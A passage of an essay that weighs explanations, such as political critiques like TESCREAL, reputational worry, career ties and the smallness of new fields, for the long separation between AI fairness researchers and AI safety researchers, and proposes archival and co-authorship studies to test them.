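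A fear of looking foolish might explain avoidance in 2014, but in that case the gap should also have closed once alignment became respectable. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to one leading training programme for alignment researchers rose about twentyfold in three years. Yet the two communities quarrelled openly in 2023, as the subject was gaining standing, and a fear of looking foolish can hardly explain that hostility.

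### Politics and power

Some critics think the communities were right to stay apart, because the two wanted different people to have power over AI. In 2016 Crawford wrote in The New York Times that "hand-wringing" about superintelligence distracted from the sexism and racism already built into algorithms. Her title, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", gave as much prominence to who sets the agenda as to what should be on it.

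Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later developed a much broader criticism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements and beliefs, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance human abilities), effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, argues that these ideas motivate much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence and descend from Anglo-American eugenics. On this view, people who warn about superintelligence and people racing to build it share an outlook, and both benefit when the public treats its arrival as the central question. A researcher who believed this would have a principled reason not to collaborate with the AI safety community.

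Gebru and Torres published their 2024 paper in the same journal issue as Ahmed and colleagues' study. Tech Policy Press quotes a statement from the issue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) makes a narrower argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Warnings of extinction treat humanity as a single victim, which makes it seem unnecessary to ask whose safety is at stake. Wang borrows the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's point that logicians write "S knows that p" as if S could be anyone, while feminist critics ask who S is. A system can do exactly what its operators intend and still harm people, as with the lender who wants to avoid minority customers. This helps explain why fairness researchers might have found alignment an unsatisfying goal even if they accepted every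 technical argument for it.

The safety community's early ties to wealthy technology founders such as Musk and Jaan Tallinn give the critics some support. But the fairness community had industry ties too, through its funding and its founders' jobs at Microsoft and Google. If closeness to wealth and power determined what people believed, the two groups' beliefs should have been more alike.

Brennan replied that the acronym joins beliefs that people often hold separately. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to become a posthuman or settle other planets. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, so assigning them one ideology seems to gain little. Brennan grants that both men share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, such as the belief that minds descended from humanity should spread to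 other stars. But Brennan adds that concern for future people is not itself strange, since most victims of climate change have not been born yet.

This is a good reply to the charge that safety ideas are uniquely dangerous, but it matters less for explaining the separation, because a correct argument can still circulate mainly among people with similar backgrounds. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accept that extreme risks deserve study, but worry that presenting safety as a matter of human survival may drive away researchers who want safe AI and do not share the associated philosophy.

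Gebru and Torres's acronym and paper came years after the communities had formed, so researchers in 2014 cannot have been responding to them. Those researchers might have sensed what the acronym describes before it had a name, as Crawford's article suggests. Showing that this kept people apart from the start would require evidence that fairness researchers knew about the safety community in 2014 and rejected its politics. O'Neil's detailed notes on the first FAT/ML workshop record no such discussion.

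### Two small new fields

The separation may need little explanation. A few hundred people studied fairness and far fewer studied long-term safety, and most of them were busy setting up institutes or finishing doctorates. A handful are known to have worked in both communities, about as many as would be expected if each had recruited at random from machine learning. New specialists usually read the papers closest to their own. Early researchers on self-driving cars and on machine translation also wrote few papers together, and nobody treats that as needing an explanation.

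Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that disagreements about AI policy do not fall neatly into a near-term and a long-term camp, and that mixed positions are "not uncommon". A researcher might, for example, take distant risks seriously but doubt that any policy written today would still be useful when those risks arrived. If many people held such positions, talk of two camps may have exaggerated a divide that mainly reflected who had time to attend which meeting.

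This explanation accounts for the low numbers but not the bad feeling. By mid-2020, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* called the division a "sore and contentious point" and said each group had a simplistic view of the other's work. Researchers on translation and on self-driving cars did not accuse each other of distracting the public. The comparison is also imperfect because fairness and safety researchers, unlike those two groups, were both trying to prevent harm from AI and sought attention from the same companies and governments.

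If the two fields formed separately because they were small, contact between them should have increased as they grew. Some contact did develop, and by 2026 there was an international association and an annual conference for "safe and ethical AI". But co-authorship between the fields was still somewhat less common than would be expected by chance.

### Where the explanations conflict

The table shows what each explanation implies about the order of events and about two difficult cases: people who worked on both kinds of problem, and the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge, which aimed to study both.

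| Explanation | What came first | People with mixed concerns | The Leverhulme centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Beliefs about which harms matter most | Should be rare | Fits badly, since it took on near and distant harms together |
| Evidence | Beliefs about what counts as proof | Should mostly share technical methods, as Milli and Adrian Weller did | Could house both groups without much joint research |
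| Careers | Social ties | Should have early contacts on both sides | Its staff fit well, since many came from the safety network; its aims do not |
| Reputation | A concern for how others would react | Should have secure jobs; Dwork did, Milli did not | Fits, since £10 million and a famous university made speculation less risky |
| Politics | Social position and outlook | Should be people who trust the institutions building AI | Fits if the safety network set the centre's agenda |
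| Small new fields | Nothing in particular | A few, by chance | Fits, as an early sign of growth |

Prunkl and Whittlestone placed the centre's research across a much wider range than that of AI Now or the Oxford governance centre, which counts against the view that caring about distant harms stops people from caring about near ones. But this breadth did not by itself bring in many people from the fairness community. The centre's best-known contributions to the subject, the papers by Whittlestone and Cave and their co-authors, argued for cooperation between the two communities but were not examples of it.

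Belief seems to have come before social ties for several founders. O'Neil began studying harmful algorithms before she knew of anyone else doing so. Yudkowsky worried about superhuman AI before he built an online following. Crawford had publicly called those worries a distraction before she went to Asilomar.

Much less is known about the people who joined later. Some LessWrong readers may have come for the posts about reasoning and picked up the concern about AI from friends they made there. A doctoral student might likewise have chosen fairness because a supervisor worked on it. If founders acted on belief and recruits followed personal or professional ties, the priorities explanation could be right about the founders and the careers explanation about the recruits.

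### Evidence that could decide between them

Records from the period would help most in choosing between these explanations, because they do not depend on anyone's memory. LessWrong's archive could show whether members wrote about AI soon after joining or only after years of discussing other topics. The Future of Life Institute's invitation lists and rejected grant proposals could show whether fairness researchers stayed away, applied and were rejected, or never heard about the funding. Correspondence among the organisers of FAT/ML might show whether they considered inviting someone from MIRI and, if so, why they did not. If they called the idea embarrassing, that would support the reputation explanation, and if they objected to MIRI's donors, that would support the political one. If they never mentioned the idea, that would suggest nobody had thought of it.

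Interviews could cover motives that people never wrote down, but they would have to include researchers who left and people who considered joining and did not. They would also need to happen soon, because people who have spent ten years in a community have had time to find good reasons for being there, and will probably remember an argument more readily than a chance event such as a lift to a conference. It would be safer to ask interviewees whom they first met in the field, and then check when the interviewees' own first papers or posts on the subject appeared, than to ask why they joined.

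Co-authorship data for 2014–2019 could separate the effects of subject and training from those of social ties. Researchers could identify 40 people from each community who were all computer scientists working on interpretability. If each were equally likely to write with any of the other 79, about 51 per cent (40 / 79) of the co-authorship links would cross between the communities. A result near 50 per cent would mean that the wider gap came mostly from differences in subject and training. If only 10 per cent crossed, those differences could not be the main reason, and careers, reputation and politics would remain as possible explanations.

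Separating those three is harder, because people choose their colleagues partly for their beliefs. The opening of Russell's centre at Berkeley in August 2016 offers a possible test. Doctoral students who had enrolled at Berkeley earlier did not choose it for the centre. If they later took up AI safety much more often than similar students at departments without such a centre, nearness probably changed what they worked on. Some may have come to Berkeley because of Russell, so the comparison should leave out his students. A similar study of departments that hired their first fairness researcher in those years would show whether nearness also led students to take up fairness research.
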